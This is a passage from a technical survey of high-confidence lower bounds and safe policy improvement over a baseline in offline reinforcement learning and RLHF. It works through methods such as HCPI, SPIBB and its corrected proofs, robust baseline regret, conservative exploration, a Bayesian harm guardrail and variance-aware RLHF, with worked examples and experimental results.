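That is a strong requirement, and meeting it lowers the guaranteed return further as the number of unknown rewards grows. Suppose a prompt has $d$ possible responses and each estimated reward has an independent normal error with a known standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $e = \hat r - r^*$ be the list of errors. The error in a policy's estimated return is $\sum_y \pi(y)e(y)$, which has standard deviation $\sigma\|\pi\|$, where $\|\pi\| = \sqrt{\sum_y \pi(y)^2}$. For one fixed policy, the 95% floor is the estimated return minus $1.645\,\sigma\|\pi\|$.

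The developer needs a multiplier $m$ such that $\sum_y \pi(y)e(y) \le m\,\sigma\|\pi\|$ for every policy $\pi$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the left side never exceeds $\|\pi\|\,\|e\|$, so any $m$ of at least $\|e\|/\sigma$ is large enough. The square of that ratio follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. For $d = 1{,}000$, its 95th percentile is about 1,075, so the multiplier is $\sqrt{1{,}075} \approx 32.8$, about twenty times the multiplier for a single fixed policy.

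Some of this penalty is avoidable. The figure of 32.8 allows for negative weights, which no policy can have, and about 24 is enough for probabilities. The shape of the set matters more. The developer could instead lower each of the 1,000 estimates by $3.9\sigma$, so that all 1,000 floors hold at once with 95% probability. Any policy's return is a weighted average of the individual rewards, so it is at least the same weighted average of their floors. For a policy that always gives one response, the penalty is then $3.9\sigma$ instead of $32.8\sigma$. The round set gives a higher floor only for policies that spread their probability over more than about 70 responses.

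Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove a corresponding result for uncertain transition probabilities. They compare a region that contains the whole vector of probabilities with a set that only has to give a valid floor for one assignment of values to the next states. With large samples and $S$ possible next states, the first is wider in some direction by a factor of at least

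$$\frac{\sqrt{\chi^2_{S-1,\,1-\alpha}}}{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)},$$

where the numerator and denominator are the two multipliers from the calculation above. The factor grows roughly with the square root of the number of states.

### Testing on fresh data

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh split the data so that they don't need a bound that holds for every policy at once. Their method uses a fifth of the recorded runs to search for one candidate policy and the rest to compute a lower bound on that candidate's return. If the bound reaches the user's chosen floor, the method returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". Because the candidate is fixed before the test, a bound for a single policy is valid however many policies the search considered.

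Suppose people rate 1,000 fresh responses from the candidate policy on a scale from 0 to 1, and their ratings equal the true reward on average. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy's true return is at least its average rating minus $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, where $n$ is the number of ratings. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 5\%$, this margin is 0.039. The margin does not depend on the number of possible responses.

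The method is therefore guaranteed to return a policy below the floor in at most 5% of data sets. Among the policies it returns, the share below the floor can be higher than 5%. If the search proposed only bad candidates, the test could still pass one in twenty, and all of those would be bad.

Thomas and colleagues compare three ways of computing the limit. One makes no assumption about the distribution of returns, while the other two, a t-test and a bootstrap (which resamples the data), are only approximately valid. In a simulation with skewed data, the assumption-free limit made no errors in 100,000 trials, although it allowed an error rate of 5%. Because it is so cautious, it needs more data. On Mountain Car, a standard control problem, it led to no change in the policy with 50 recorded runs but found an improvement with 900. When they repeated the method, collecting new data with each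 accepted policy, bootstrap limits gave improvements with as few as 50 runs. Fewer than 0.6% of the policies accepted this way on Mountain Car were below the floor.

Repeated testing reintroduces the selection problem. The original paper bounded the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in $k$ rounds by $2\delta$. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"*, corrected this to $k\delta$. At 5% per round, the corrected bound reaches 100% after twenty rounds, so it no longer guarantees anything about the whole series. The version used in most of the experiments also reused old test data in later rounds, although those data had influenced which policies were tested. The original paper acknowledges that this breaks the strict guarantee after the first change of policy and argues that the effect is small.

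These experiments had access to recorded rewards. A test on fresh data guarantees much less when the developer has only a learned reward, as an application to language models shows. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) train one model of helpfulness and another of harmfulness, called the cost model. They tune a language model for helpfulness under a pessimistic limit on cost, then test it on held-out prompts. They accept it only if an upper confidence limit on its average cost, as scored by the cost model, is below a threshold.

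Their theorem bounds the probability of returning an unsafe model, where "unsafe" means that the cost model's average output is too high. The test corrects for having searched over many policies but not for errors in the cost model. If the cost model scores a harmful kind of response as harmless, testing on new prompts will not reveal the mistake, because the same cost model scores the new responses. By the replacement test, the theorem implies nothing about true harm unless a further premise connects the cost model's output to it. The threshold is also a problem, because Chittepu and colleagues fit the cost model only to comparisons, which do not determine the zero of its scale.

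### Fixing the data and varying the reward

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, take a Bayesian approach. Their percentile criterion chooses a policy and a floor together:

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\; y \quad\text{subject to}\quad P\big(J_r(\pi) \ge y \mid \text{data}\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $r$ is now a draw from the posterior. (Their uncertainty includes the transition probabilities, but the definition is the same.) The best $y$ for a given policy is essentially its value at risk, so this is one of the measures from the previous section. It becomes a floor on true return if the posterior gives the right probabilities for $r^*$.

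Under this reading, choosing a policy based on the data does not weaken the guarantee. Once the data are fixed, so is the chosen policy, and only the reward remains uncertain. If each policy's floor holds with 95% posterior probability, so does the floor of whichever policy the developer picks. Across many problems whose true rewards were drawn from the prior, at least 95% of the chosen policies would meet their floors.

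The success rate can be much lower for one particular true reward. In the example of the hundred equally good policies, suppose the developer has a flat prior, which treats all values of each return as equally plausible. Each posterior floor is then the estimate minus 1.645 standard errors, as before. The developer assigns 95% probability to the selected policy's return being at least its floor, yet in 99% of data sets that floor is too high. A prior that made similar returns more likely would have pulled the extreme estimates towards the average. Under the Bayesian reading, the prior has to correct for the selection of the policy, which other approaches handle with wider limits or fresh data.

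The percentile criterion is NP-hard to optimise exactly, so researchers usually approximate it with robust Markov decision processes, in which an opponent picks the worst transition probabilities from a set. If the set has 95% posterior probability, the two-step proof gives a valid lower bound on the return, though the bound is often low.

Both Behzadian and colleagues and Lobo and colleagues illustrate this with a task that has one action and three outcomes, worth 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior gives the bad outcome an average probability of 1 in 21, and its formula is simple enough to calculate the floor at 80% confidence exactly, which is 0.153. A set of standard shape gives a floor of −0.06 in one paper and 0.025 in the other. The papers' improved methods give 0.16 and 0.17, slightly above the exact value, probably because both use random samples from the posterior. One action allows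 only one policy, so the same behaviour can have a floor of −0.06 or 0.15 depending on the choice of set.

Petrik and Russell use this freedom to fit the set to the optimal policy alone. Their algorithm starts with a guess at each state's value and builds a small set that gives a safe estimate for those values. It then finds the best policy for that set, calculates the state values under that policy, and enlarges the set to give a safe estimate for them too. It repeats this until the set is already safe for the newest values. The final set may be far too small to contain the true model with 95% probability, but the floor for the final policy is still valid. This depends on the Bayesian reading, because in repeated data collection the state values would vary with the data and selecting them would again affect the guarantee.

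In a test with a single action and a 95% target, floors from ordinary confidence regions were never too high, while floors from the fitted sets were too high about 5% of the time, as intended. On complete tasks with many states, neither method's floors were ever too high, so even the fitted sets gave lower floors than necessary.

### Floors in experiments

Behzadian and colleagues report lower bounds on return that hold with 95% confidence for several standard tasks. The nominal return in the table is the return the best policy would get if the average estimated model were exact. "Reshaped" uncertainty sets are narrow in the directions that affect the return most.

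| Task | Nominal return | Bayesian, standard set | Bayesian, reshaped | Frequentist, standard set | Frequentist, reshaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim (swimming against a current) | 63,080 | 25,252 | 47,284 | 12,555 | 29,472 |
| Machine replacement | −16.8 | −42.0 | −23.7 | −115.0 | −34.5 |
| Pest control | −4,127 | −25,741 | −12,200 | −27,501 | −27,047 |
| Inventory | 163.1 | 3.6 | 15.0 | −8.9 | 0.9 |

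The frequentist guaranteed minimums require no prior and hold over repeated data sets for any true model, but they are lower in every row. The last column has weaker support than the others because its theorem requires separate data for choosing the shape, and the experiments reused the same data.

In some rows, the confidence level explains little of the gap. Accepting a 50% chance of error instead of 5% raises the standard Bayesian floor only from −25,741 to −25,706 for pest control, and from 3.64 to 3.75 for inventory. These floors are low mainly because of the size and shape of sets built to cover every state and action.

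The nominal return is an estimate for a policy chosen because it scored well, so the winner's curse probably inflates it. The table therefore can't show how much true return the cautious policies gave up. Lobo and colleagues came closer to measuring this by computing each policy's 5th-percentile return over a separate sample of posterior models. On their inventory task, the policy from their percentile method scored 458, compared with 370 for the policy from a standard Bayesian region and 0 for the policy from a frequentist Hoeffding set. At least by that measure, oversized sets can lead to worse policies as well as lower guaranteed minimum returns.

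### Bounding the probability of harm

The same two steps can put an upper bound on the probability of a bad event. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a guardrail that blocks an AI's proposed action if the action might be too dangerous. The guardrail has a list of theories about the world, each with a posterior weight and a predicted probability that the action causes harm. It keeps a plausible set of these theories and uses the highest predicted probability in that set. If the true theory is in the set, the true probability of harm cannot be higher than this maximum.

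A theory belongs to the plausible set if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all more probable theories. That combined weight is at most 1, so every theory with a weight of at least $\alpha$ qualifies. Let $p$ be the prior weight of the true theory. The reciprocal of its posterior weight never increases on average as data arrive, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the posterior weight never falls below $\delta p$. If $\alpha < \delta p$, the true theory stays in the set permanently with at least that probability.

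The probability here is over data generated by a fixed true theory. The bound covers every action at every time, so it still holds for whichever action is selected. The prior can be inaccurate as long as it gives the true theory some weight, but the developer has to choose $\alpha$ small enough for that weight, which is usually unknown.

Small values of $\alpha$ make the guardrail very cautious. In the experiment, an agent chooses among ten slot-machine arms, and an unusually high reward makes the machine explode. There are 1,024 candidate theories with equal prior weight, so a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. With $\alpha$ close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions, the agent died often, and the guardrail usually underestimated the danger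 of arms with a true 50% chance of causing an explosion.

Risk can also accumulate across actions when the limit applies to each action separately. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when its limit was a 10% risk per action. An agent that took a 10% risk at each of the 25 steps would die with probability $1 - 0.9^{25}$, or about 93%.

### A floor is not a ranking

None of these results shows that the conservative policy is better than the plug-in maximiser, which also has a floor. If all three intervals in the running example are valid, B's true return is at least 0.55 and C's is at least 0.40. Both bounds would still hold if C's true return were 0.90. C's floor is lower because its return is more uncertain. If more data narrowed C's margin from 0.30 to 0.05 and left its estimate at 0.70, its floor would be 0.65 and the pessimistic developer would switch to it.

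A guaranteed minimum is most useful when the developer knows what level of return is acceptable. If the intervals are valid, B meets a requirement of 0.50, and C may not. Both meet a requirement of 0.35, so the guarantee gives no reason to prefer B over C, which has the higher estimate. Often the requirement is to do at least as well as the model already in service. That model's true return is also uncertain, so the developer needs a bound on the difference between its return and the new policy's.

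## Guaranteed improvement over a baseline policy

A method achieves safe policy improvement over the baseline $\pi_b$ if the policy $\hat\pi$ that it chooses from the data satisfies

$$P\big(J^*(\hat\pi) \ge J^*(\pi_b) - \zeta\big) \;\ge\; 1-\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error and $\zeta$ is the margin. If $\zeta = 0$, the new policy is at least as good as the baseline. If $\zeta$ is positive, the new policy may be worse by up to that amount, so a "safe improvement" can be a small deterioration.

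### Maximising the worst-case difference

Let $\mathcal{R}$ be a confidence set of reward functions. For each policy, take its gain over the baseline under every function in the set, and choose the policy whose smallest gain is largest:

$$\hat\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \big[J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_b)\big].$$

The baseline must be one of the policies available. Its gain over itself is zero under every reward function, so its smallest gain is zero, and the chosen policy's smallest gain must be at least that. If $r^*$ belongs to the set, then

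$$J^*(\hat\pi) - J^*(\pi_b) \;\ge\; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big[J_r(\hat\pi) - J_r(\pi_b)\big] \;\ge\; 0.$$

A valid set contains $r^*$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, so the method achieves safe policy improvement with $\zeta = 0$, no matter how many policies the developer searched.

In the running example, B's smallest gain over A is $0.55 - 0.52 = 0.03$, C's is $0.40 - 0.52 = -0.12$, and A's is 0. The rule therefore chooses B, which is guaranteed to gain at least 0.03 if the intervals are valid. This conclusion depends on only one end of each interval, so the 92.5% guarantee for the three floors applies here too.

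Subtracting the ends of separate intervals gives a lower limit that is lower than necessary. If the errors in A and B are normal and independent, the 95% interval for the difference between A and B is 0.10 ± 0.054, so the lower limit is 0.046. The limit is higher still if A and B often give the same responses, because an error in the reward of a shared response cancels out.

A floor such as 0.55 depends on a convention for the unknown zero of the reward scale. That zero also cancels in the difference between the two policies' returns, because adding a constant to the reward, even a different one for each prompt, changes both returns equally. Comparisons alone can therefore support a claim of improvement over a baseline.

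The form of the penalty changes too. Suppose that, for one prompt, the rewards may differ from their estimates by any vector of length at most $c$. The smallest gain is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[\hat r] - c\,\|\pi - \pi_b\|.$$

For the same set, the penalty on an ordinary worst-case return is $c\,\|\pi\|$, which is smaller for policies that spread their probability widely. The new penalty depends on the distance from the baseline and is zero at the baseline. With only two responses and an estimated gap of $g$ between them, moving probability $t$ to the better one changes the smallest gain by $t(g - \sqrt{2}\,c)$. The rule keeps the baseline when $g$ is below about $1.41c$ and otherwise moves all the probability to the response with the higher estimate.

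### How an ordinary worst case can discard a better baseline

Maximising the worst-case return does not have this property, even with a valid set. Suppose there are two possible reward functions and two policies.

| Policy | Return under reward 1 | Return under reward 2 | Worst return | Worst gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Alternative | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.7 |

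The ordinary worst-case rule picks the alternative because 0.3 is more than 0.2. If reward 1 is the true one, the developer loses 0.7 by replacing the baseline. The guaranteed minimum of 0.3 was correct, but it did not guarantee that the alternative would do at least as well as the baseline.

The relative rule keeps the baseline. Mixing in the alternative with probability $p$ would not help, because the worst gain would be $-0.7p$. If reward 2 is true, however, the baseline earns 0.1 less than the alternative. A developer who needs a return of at least 0.25 should prefer the alternative, and one who must not make things worse should prefer the baseline.

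A simple repair is to find the policy with the best worst-case return and deploy it only if its lowest possible return is at least the baseline's highest possible return. This test is safe but rejects many good policies. In the running example, even A would fail it when compared with itself, because A's lowest possible return is 0.48 and its highest is 0.52.

### Robust baseline regret

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, developed the relative rule for tasks with many steps. They treat the reward as known and the transition probabilities as uncertain, and say that extending the approach to estimated rewards is straightforward.

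In one of their examples, a new policy gains 1 over the baseline by making a better choice in a well-understood state. Both policies then act identically in a poorly understood state, which is worth either 10 or −10. The baseline therefore returns 10 or −10, and the new policy returns 11 or −9. The simple test compares the new policy's worst return, −9, with the baseline's best, 10, and rejects it, although the new policy gains exactly 1 in both cases.

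The best policy under the relative rule may have to be random. Suppose the baseline is worth 2 under one model and 1 under another. One alternative is worth 3 and 1, so it gains 1 under the first model and nothing under the second. Another is worth 2 and 2, so it gains only under the second model, also by 1. Each alternative therefore has a smallest gain of 0, but choosing between them with a coin flip guarantees an expected gain of 0.5 under either model.

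Petrik and colleagues prove that the policy chosen by the relative rule is safe whenever the true model lies in the set, but that finding this policy is NP-hard. Even calculating the smallest gain of a given policy is hard, because the opponent has to choose one set of transition probabilities that affects both that policy and the baseline. When the transition probabilities are known and only the reward is uncertain, convex optimisation can find the best policy if the confidence set is convex.

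Their practical algorithm assumes that the model has no errors for the actions the baseline takes. The baseline's return is then a fixed number, and the relative problem becomes an ordinary worst-case problem that a computer can solve efficiently. On a simulated website, where states represented customers' satisfaction and progress, the algorithm did better than the other methods when data were scarce. The plug-in maximiser was sometimes much worse than the baseline. But the assumption is strong. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) point out in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* that if the baseline takes every action at least occasionally, the assumption removes all the uncertainty and the algorithm becomes the plug-in maximiser.

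### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche and colleagues avoid the hard optimisation problem by restricting which policies the developer may choose. Their method, SPIBB, counts how often each state–action pair (an action taken in a particular situation) appears in the data. If the count is at or below a threshold $N_\wedge$, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the baseline. SPIBB assigns the remaining probability to maximise estimated return, so it is a plug-in maximiser over a restricted set of policies.

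The paper illustrates one step of the method with four actions. The last column shows a variant that may also reduce the probability of rarely seen actions.

| Action | Estimated value | Baseline probability | Enough data? | SPIBB | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | No | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 |

An unrestricted maximiser would always take action 4. SPIBB leaves its probability at 0.2 because the high estimate rests on too few observations.

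Let $\hat J$ be return in the model estimated from the data, $V_{\max}$ the largest possible size of a return, and $\gamma$ the discount factor, by which a reward loses value with each step of delay. For $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, SPIBB achieves safe policy improvement with the margin

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\log\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - \hat J(\pi_b)\big].$$

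The proof first shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated return of every permitted policy differs from its true return by at most half the first term. This is plausible because the baseline generated the data, and permitted policies depart from it only where data are plentiful. The estimated gain in brackets can therefore be wrong by at most the first term, with up to half the error coming from each of the two policies. The estimated gain is never negative, because the baseline is a permitted policy and $\hat\pi$ has the highest estimated return of all permitted policies.

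The bound is too loose to be useful in one of the experiments, which uses a five-by-five grid with four actions, $\gamma = 0.95$ and returns between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 20 and $\delta = 5\%$, the first term is about 128. The theorem then guarantees that the new policy's return is lower than the baseline's by at most 128 minus the estimated gain, but no loss can exceed 1 anyway. Reducing the first term to 0.1 would take a threshold of about 33 million observations per state–action pair.

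Yet SPIBB did well in the experiments. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 data sets and looked at the average return in the worst 1% of runs. On the grid, SPIBB with a threshold of 20 was safe by this measure. The plug-in maximiser improved on the baseline on average but sometimes learned disastrous policies, even from large data sets. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that the data may contain only one or two examples, and a lucky outcome makes such an action look good. (Policies that maximised the ordinary worst case did even worse than the plug-in maximiser.)

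SPIBB's benefit depended on how good the baseline was. In randomly generated tasks where the baseline was only slightly better than acting at random, the plug-in maximiser was safe and had one of the best average returns, while SPIBB was too cautious on small data sets. When the baseline was close to optimal, only SPIBB and its variant were safe in the worst 1% of runs.

The theorem explains little of this success, since its margin was far too large to rule out any loss. The variant in the last column of the table has no guarantee, yet it was usually safer than the version with the proof. The theorem also explains little of the success of a neural-network version, which steered a simulated helicopter using approximate counts. Ordinary deep reinforcement learning produced policies much worse than the baseline, whereas the SPIBB version improved the average return and, with a threshold of 8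 or more, also improved the average of the worst 10% of runs.

### A corrected proof and smaller sample sizes

A hard threshold treats 20 observations and 21 very differently. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaced the threshold with a budget. The new policy may change the probability of any action, but in each state the changes, weighted by each action's uncertainty, must add up to no more than $\epsilon$. The paper gave a proof that the resulting algorithm is safe.

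Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, showed that the proof depends on an assumption that fails in very simple tasks. The assumption is that, on average, the margin of error at the next state–action pair is less than $1/\gamma$ times the current one. Suppose a state leads to one of $n$ end states with equal probability. Each end state then has about $1/n$ as much data, so its margin is about $\sqrt{n}$ times as wide. With $\gamma = 0.95$ the ratio must be below about 1.05, but two end states already give 1.41. In randomly generated tasks with discount factors above 0.6, Scholl and colleagues found no baseline and data set that satisfied the assumption throughout.

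The repaired algorithm adds a condition that, in every state, the new policy must prefer actions that did at least as well on average as the baseline's, judging by the returns recorded when the baseline took them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, such a policy loses at most $\epsilon G_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ compared with the baseline, where $G_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a single run's return. The proof requires independent returns for each state–action pair. The original algorithm still worked well in experiments despite its flawed theorem. It did slightly better than the repaired version, and the best member of the family was another variant without a proof.

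Scholl and colleagues also tested whether the valid guarantees are useful. In their simulation, a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall but returns to the start if it goes over. They wanted a guarantee that the new policy would be at most 8 points worse than the baseline. At 95% confidence, the SPIBB formula requires about 2.1 million observations of each state–action pair for this guarantee, even though the task has only 25 states and five actions. (The paper gives 1.83 million, which corresponds to 5% confidence.) They left SPIBB out of the test because it would have returned the baseline.

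The repaired algorithm did produce new policies. The baseline's return was 29.5, so the guarantee was a return of at least 21.5. With a million recorded steps, the worst 1% of runs averaged 32.1, or 35.4 with an error bound that accounts for the variance in the data. The guarantee held in all 10,000 runs, although the settings allowed it to fail in 1% of them, so it was looser than necessary.

*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) reduced the data requirement without changing the SPIBB algorithm. Much of the requirement comes from the term $2^{|S|}$, which allows for an action that could lead to any state. The proof rewrites each such action as a chain of two-way choices. The next state is either the first on a list or not; if not, it is either the second or not, and so on. A probability with two outcomes is easier to estimate, and the logarithm in the bound becomes $\log(8|S|^2|A|^2/\delta)$.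 The required number of observations then grows with the logarithm of the number of states rather than in proportion to it.

For a problem with 100 states, four actions, $\gamma = 0.95$ and returns of size at most 1, the original formula requires about 100 million observations per state–action pair for a margin of 0.1 at 90% confidence. The new formula requires about 21 million. A further refinement lowers the number, but it stays above 10 million, which Wienhöft and colleagues call infeasible. They therefore set the threshold by experiment, as earlier researchers did. When they chose thresholds that give equal guarantees, their best version began to improve on the grid baseline with about half as much data as standard SPIBB.

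*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses known relationships between transition probabilities, so that observations of one action also help to estimate the effects of others. *Deep SPI* (2025) proves improvement theorems for neural-network policies that learn online instead of from a fixed data set, provided each update stays close to the current policy.

### Relative pessimism with learned values

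Counting visits is impossible when almost every situation is new, as with language models. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) applies the relative rule without counts. One network, the actor, is the new policy, and another, the critic, estimates the long-run value of each action. Training pushes the critic towards estimates that fit the data but make the actor look as bad as possible compared with the baseline, and pushes the actor to do well even under those estimates.

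Let $f(s,\pi)$ be the critic's average value for the actions that $\pi$ takes in state $s$. For a given policy, the critic minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[f(s,\pi) - f(s,a)\big] \;+\; \beta\,\mathcal{E}(f,\pi),$$

where $a$ is the baseline's recorded action, $\mathcal{E}$ measures how badly $f$ fits the recorded rewards and transitions, and $\beta$ sets the weight of that fit. The actor then maximises the first term.

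The proof of improvement has the same structure as before. The true values of policy $\pi$ fit perfectly, so $\mathcal{E} = 0$ for them, and the first term equals the true gain over the baseline, multiplied by $1-\gamma$. If the critic can represent the true values, the minimum it finds cannot exceed this scaled gain. The actor therefore maximises a lower bound on the scaled gain. The bound is zero for the baseline, so the policy that maximises it is at least as good as the baseline for every $\beta \ge 0$.

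This version of the theorem assumes unlimited data, a critic flexible enough to represent the true values, and a baseline that the actor can imitate. At $\beta = 0$ the method does not use the recorded rewards and can do little more than imitate the baseline. A developer can start there and raise $\beta$ gradually, testing each policy. Maximising an ordinary worst-case return has no such starting point, and its theorems guarantee improvement only for well-chosen settings. In one simulated control task, the method of Cheng and colleagues beat the baseline for values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10, while the ordinary version did so only in a narrow range.

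### Staying above the baseline while learning

A system that continues to learn after deployment has to try policies whose returns it does not yet know. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, limit the total cost of these trials. For a task made up of separate episodes, with policy $\pi_j$ used in episode $j$, their condition is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} J^*(\pi_j) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,k\,J^*(\pi_b) \quad \text{for every } k,$$

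where $\alpha$ is the share of the baseline's return that the developer is willing to give up.

The constraint is cumulative, so an individual policy can be much worse than the baseline. Suppose the baseline earns 0.50 per episode and $\alpha$ is 10%. After 100 episodes with the baseline, the total is 50. The constraint requires only 49.95 after 111 episodes, so the next 11 episodes could earn nothing.

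The algorithm proposes an optimistic policy, the one that would be best if the uncertain quantities took favourable values. It then pessimistically estimates the total return, including the return from the proposed policy. If this estimate meets the condition, the algorithm uses the new policy, and otherwise it uses the baseline. Garcelon and colleagues prove that the condition holds at every step with high probability, and that the accumulated regret over $T$ steps grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, the same rate as for the unconstrained algorithm.

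In a simulated stock-control problem, the average reward was 0.565 per step for the baseline and 0.603 for the best policy. Over 100 runs of 70,000 steps, the constrained algorithm never broke the condition. The unconstrained algorithm broke it often in the first 15,000 steps but learned faster.

Improvement is harder to guarantee in tasks without separate episodes, because a bad trial can leave the system in a state where even the baseline earns less than usual. The proof for such tasks assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state. This excludes irreversible damage, which later gains could not offset.

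### What the guarantee takes from the baseline

Returning the baseline unchanged satisfies every guarantee in this section, with no data and with $\zeta = 0$. A method that rarely returns a policy worse than the baseline is therefore not necessarily useful. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) reports how often its method returns a worse policy and how often it returns a better one. The method uses the baseline in uncertain cases and calculates a lower confidence limit on the gain from separate data. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, it returned a worse policy at most 5% of the time.

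The guarantees also take the baseline's quality as given. If the baseline's true return is 0.05, a new policy with a return of 0.05 satisfies them. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, criticise SPIBB for assuming that the baseline is safe and putting no limit on the danger of the new policy. Before SPIBB starts, they apply a shield that removes any action with too high a worst-case chance of entering an unsafe state before reaching a target, or of never reaching it. They calculate this chance using an interval for each transition probability, estimated from the data.

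In most tests on four benchmarks, the shield prevented unsafe policies and raised both average and worst-case returns, especially with little data. It requires a list of the unsafe states and knowledge of which transitions are possible. The risk threshold applies from each state onwards and doesn't count risks already taken, so the total risk over a run can exceed it.

Losses within a positive margin can accumulate when each accepted policy becomes the next baseline. If each update is allowed to lose up to 0.03, ten updates can lose 0.30 in total without breaking any of the ten guarantees. Comparing each new policy with the original baseline avoids this drift, but the old data may cover later policies poorly.

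Most of these theorems also assume that the reward is known or that the recorded rewards are samples of the true one. If a developer runs SPIBB on scores from a learned reward model, the theorem limits the loss in average score but, like the earlier test based on a learned cost model, implies nothing about $r^*$.

A guarantee that B is better than A does not show that C is worse than A. In the running example, the intervals allow C's gain over A to be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.52. The probability that this gain is negative depends on how the errors in the learned reward are distributed, which the intervals don't specify.

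## Being less likely than a maximiser to fall below the baseline

A developer who knows how the errors in a learned reward are distributed can easily calculate the probability that a new policy is worse than the baseline. In the running example, suppose the margins are 95% intervals with independent normal errors and the developer has a flat prior. Policy C then has about a 10% chance of being worse than A, and B has about a 1 in 7,000 chance.

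In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) proved that a variance-aware RLHF policy is no more likely than a vanilla one to do worse than the reference policy, which serves as the baseline. Unlike the vanilla policy, the variance-aware policy changes the probability of a response less when that response's reward is uncertain. Banerjee and colleagues restated the theorem in July 2025.

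### The theorem and its proof

For a single prompt, the vector $r^*$ lists the true rewards of the possible responses. The theorem assumes that each learned reward equals the true reward plus an independent normal error with mean zero and a known variance, which can differ between responses. In symbols, $\hat r \sim \mathcal{N}(r^*, \Sigma)$, where $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix of the variances.

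Both policies maximise the average learned reward, $\pi^\top \hat r$, within a limited distance of the reference policy $\pi_0$. They differ in how they measure distance:

$$\text{vanilla } \pi_1:\ \ \|\pi-\pi_0\|^2 \le \varepsilon, \qquad\quad \text{variance-aware } \pi_2:\ \ (\pi-\pi_0)^\top\Sigma\,(\pi-\pi_0) \le \tilde\varepsilon.$$

The variance-aware constraint multiplies each squared change in probability by the variance of that response's reward, so changes to uncertain responses use up more of the allowance. The theorem states that

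$$P\big(J^*(\pi_2) \le J^*(\pi_0)\big) \;\le\; P\big(J^*(\pi_1) \le J^*(\pi_0)\big).$$

The proof of Banerjee and colleagues first solves the two problems. Each policy goes as far as its constraint allows, so

$$\pi_1 = \pi_0 + a\,\hat r, \qquad \pi_2 = \pi_0 + b\,\Sigma^{-1}\hat r,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive numbers that depend on the size of the allowance. The true gains over the reference policy are $a\,\hat r^\top r^*$ and $b\,\hat r^\top\Sigma^{-1}r^*$. A policy falls short when its gain is zero or negative, and positive multipliers don't affect that. Without them, the vanilla gain is normal with mean $\|r^*\|^2$ and variance $r^{*\top}\Sigma r^*$. The variance-aware gain is normal with mean and variance both equal to $r^{*\top}\Sigma^{-1}r^*$. If $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, the failure probabilities are

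$$P_1 = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\|r^*\|^2}{\sqrt{r^{*\top}\Sigma\, r^*}}\right), \qquad P_2 = \Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{r^{*\top}\Sigma^{-1} r^*}\right).$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\|r^*\|^2 = \big(\Sigma^{1/2}r^*\big)^\top\big(\Sigma^{-1/2}r^*\big) \le \sqrt{r^{*\top}\Sigma\, r^*}\,\sqrt{r^{*\top}\Sigma^{-1}r^*}.$$

Dividing both sides by $\sqrt{r^{*\top}\Sigma r^*}$ gives $P_2 \le P_1$.

This result isn't true by definition, because both probabilities concern the true return and neither policy minimises them. A developer couldn't calculate them without knowing $r^*$.

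### Closeness to the reference policy plays no part

The multipliers $a$ and $b$ alone capture how far each policy moves, and they drop out of the proof. The theorem sets $\tilde\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ times the smallest variance, so that the variance-aware policy has no more room to move than the vanilla one. Banerjee and colleagues say this makes the comparison fair, but the proof doesn't use it. The formula for $P_2$ would be the same even if the variance-aware policy moved a hundred times as far.

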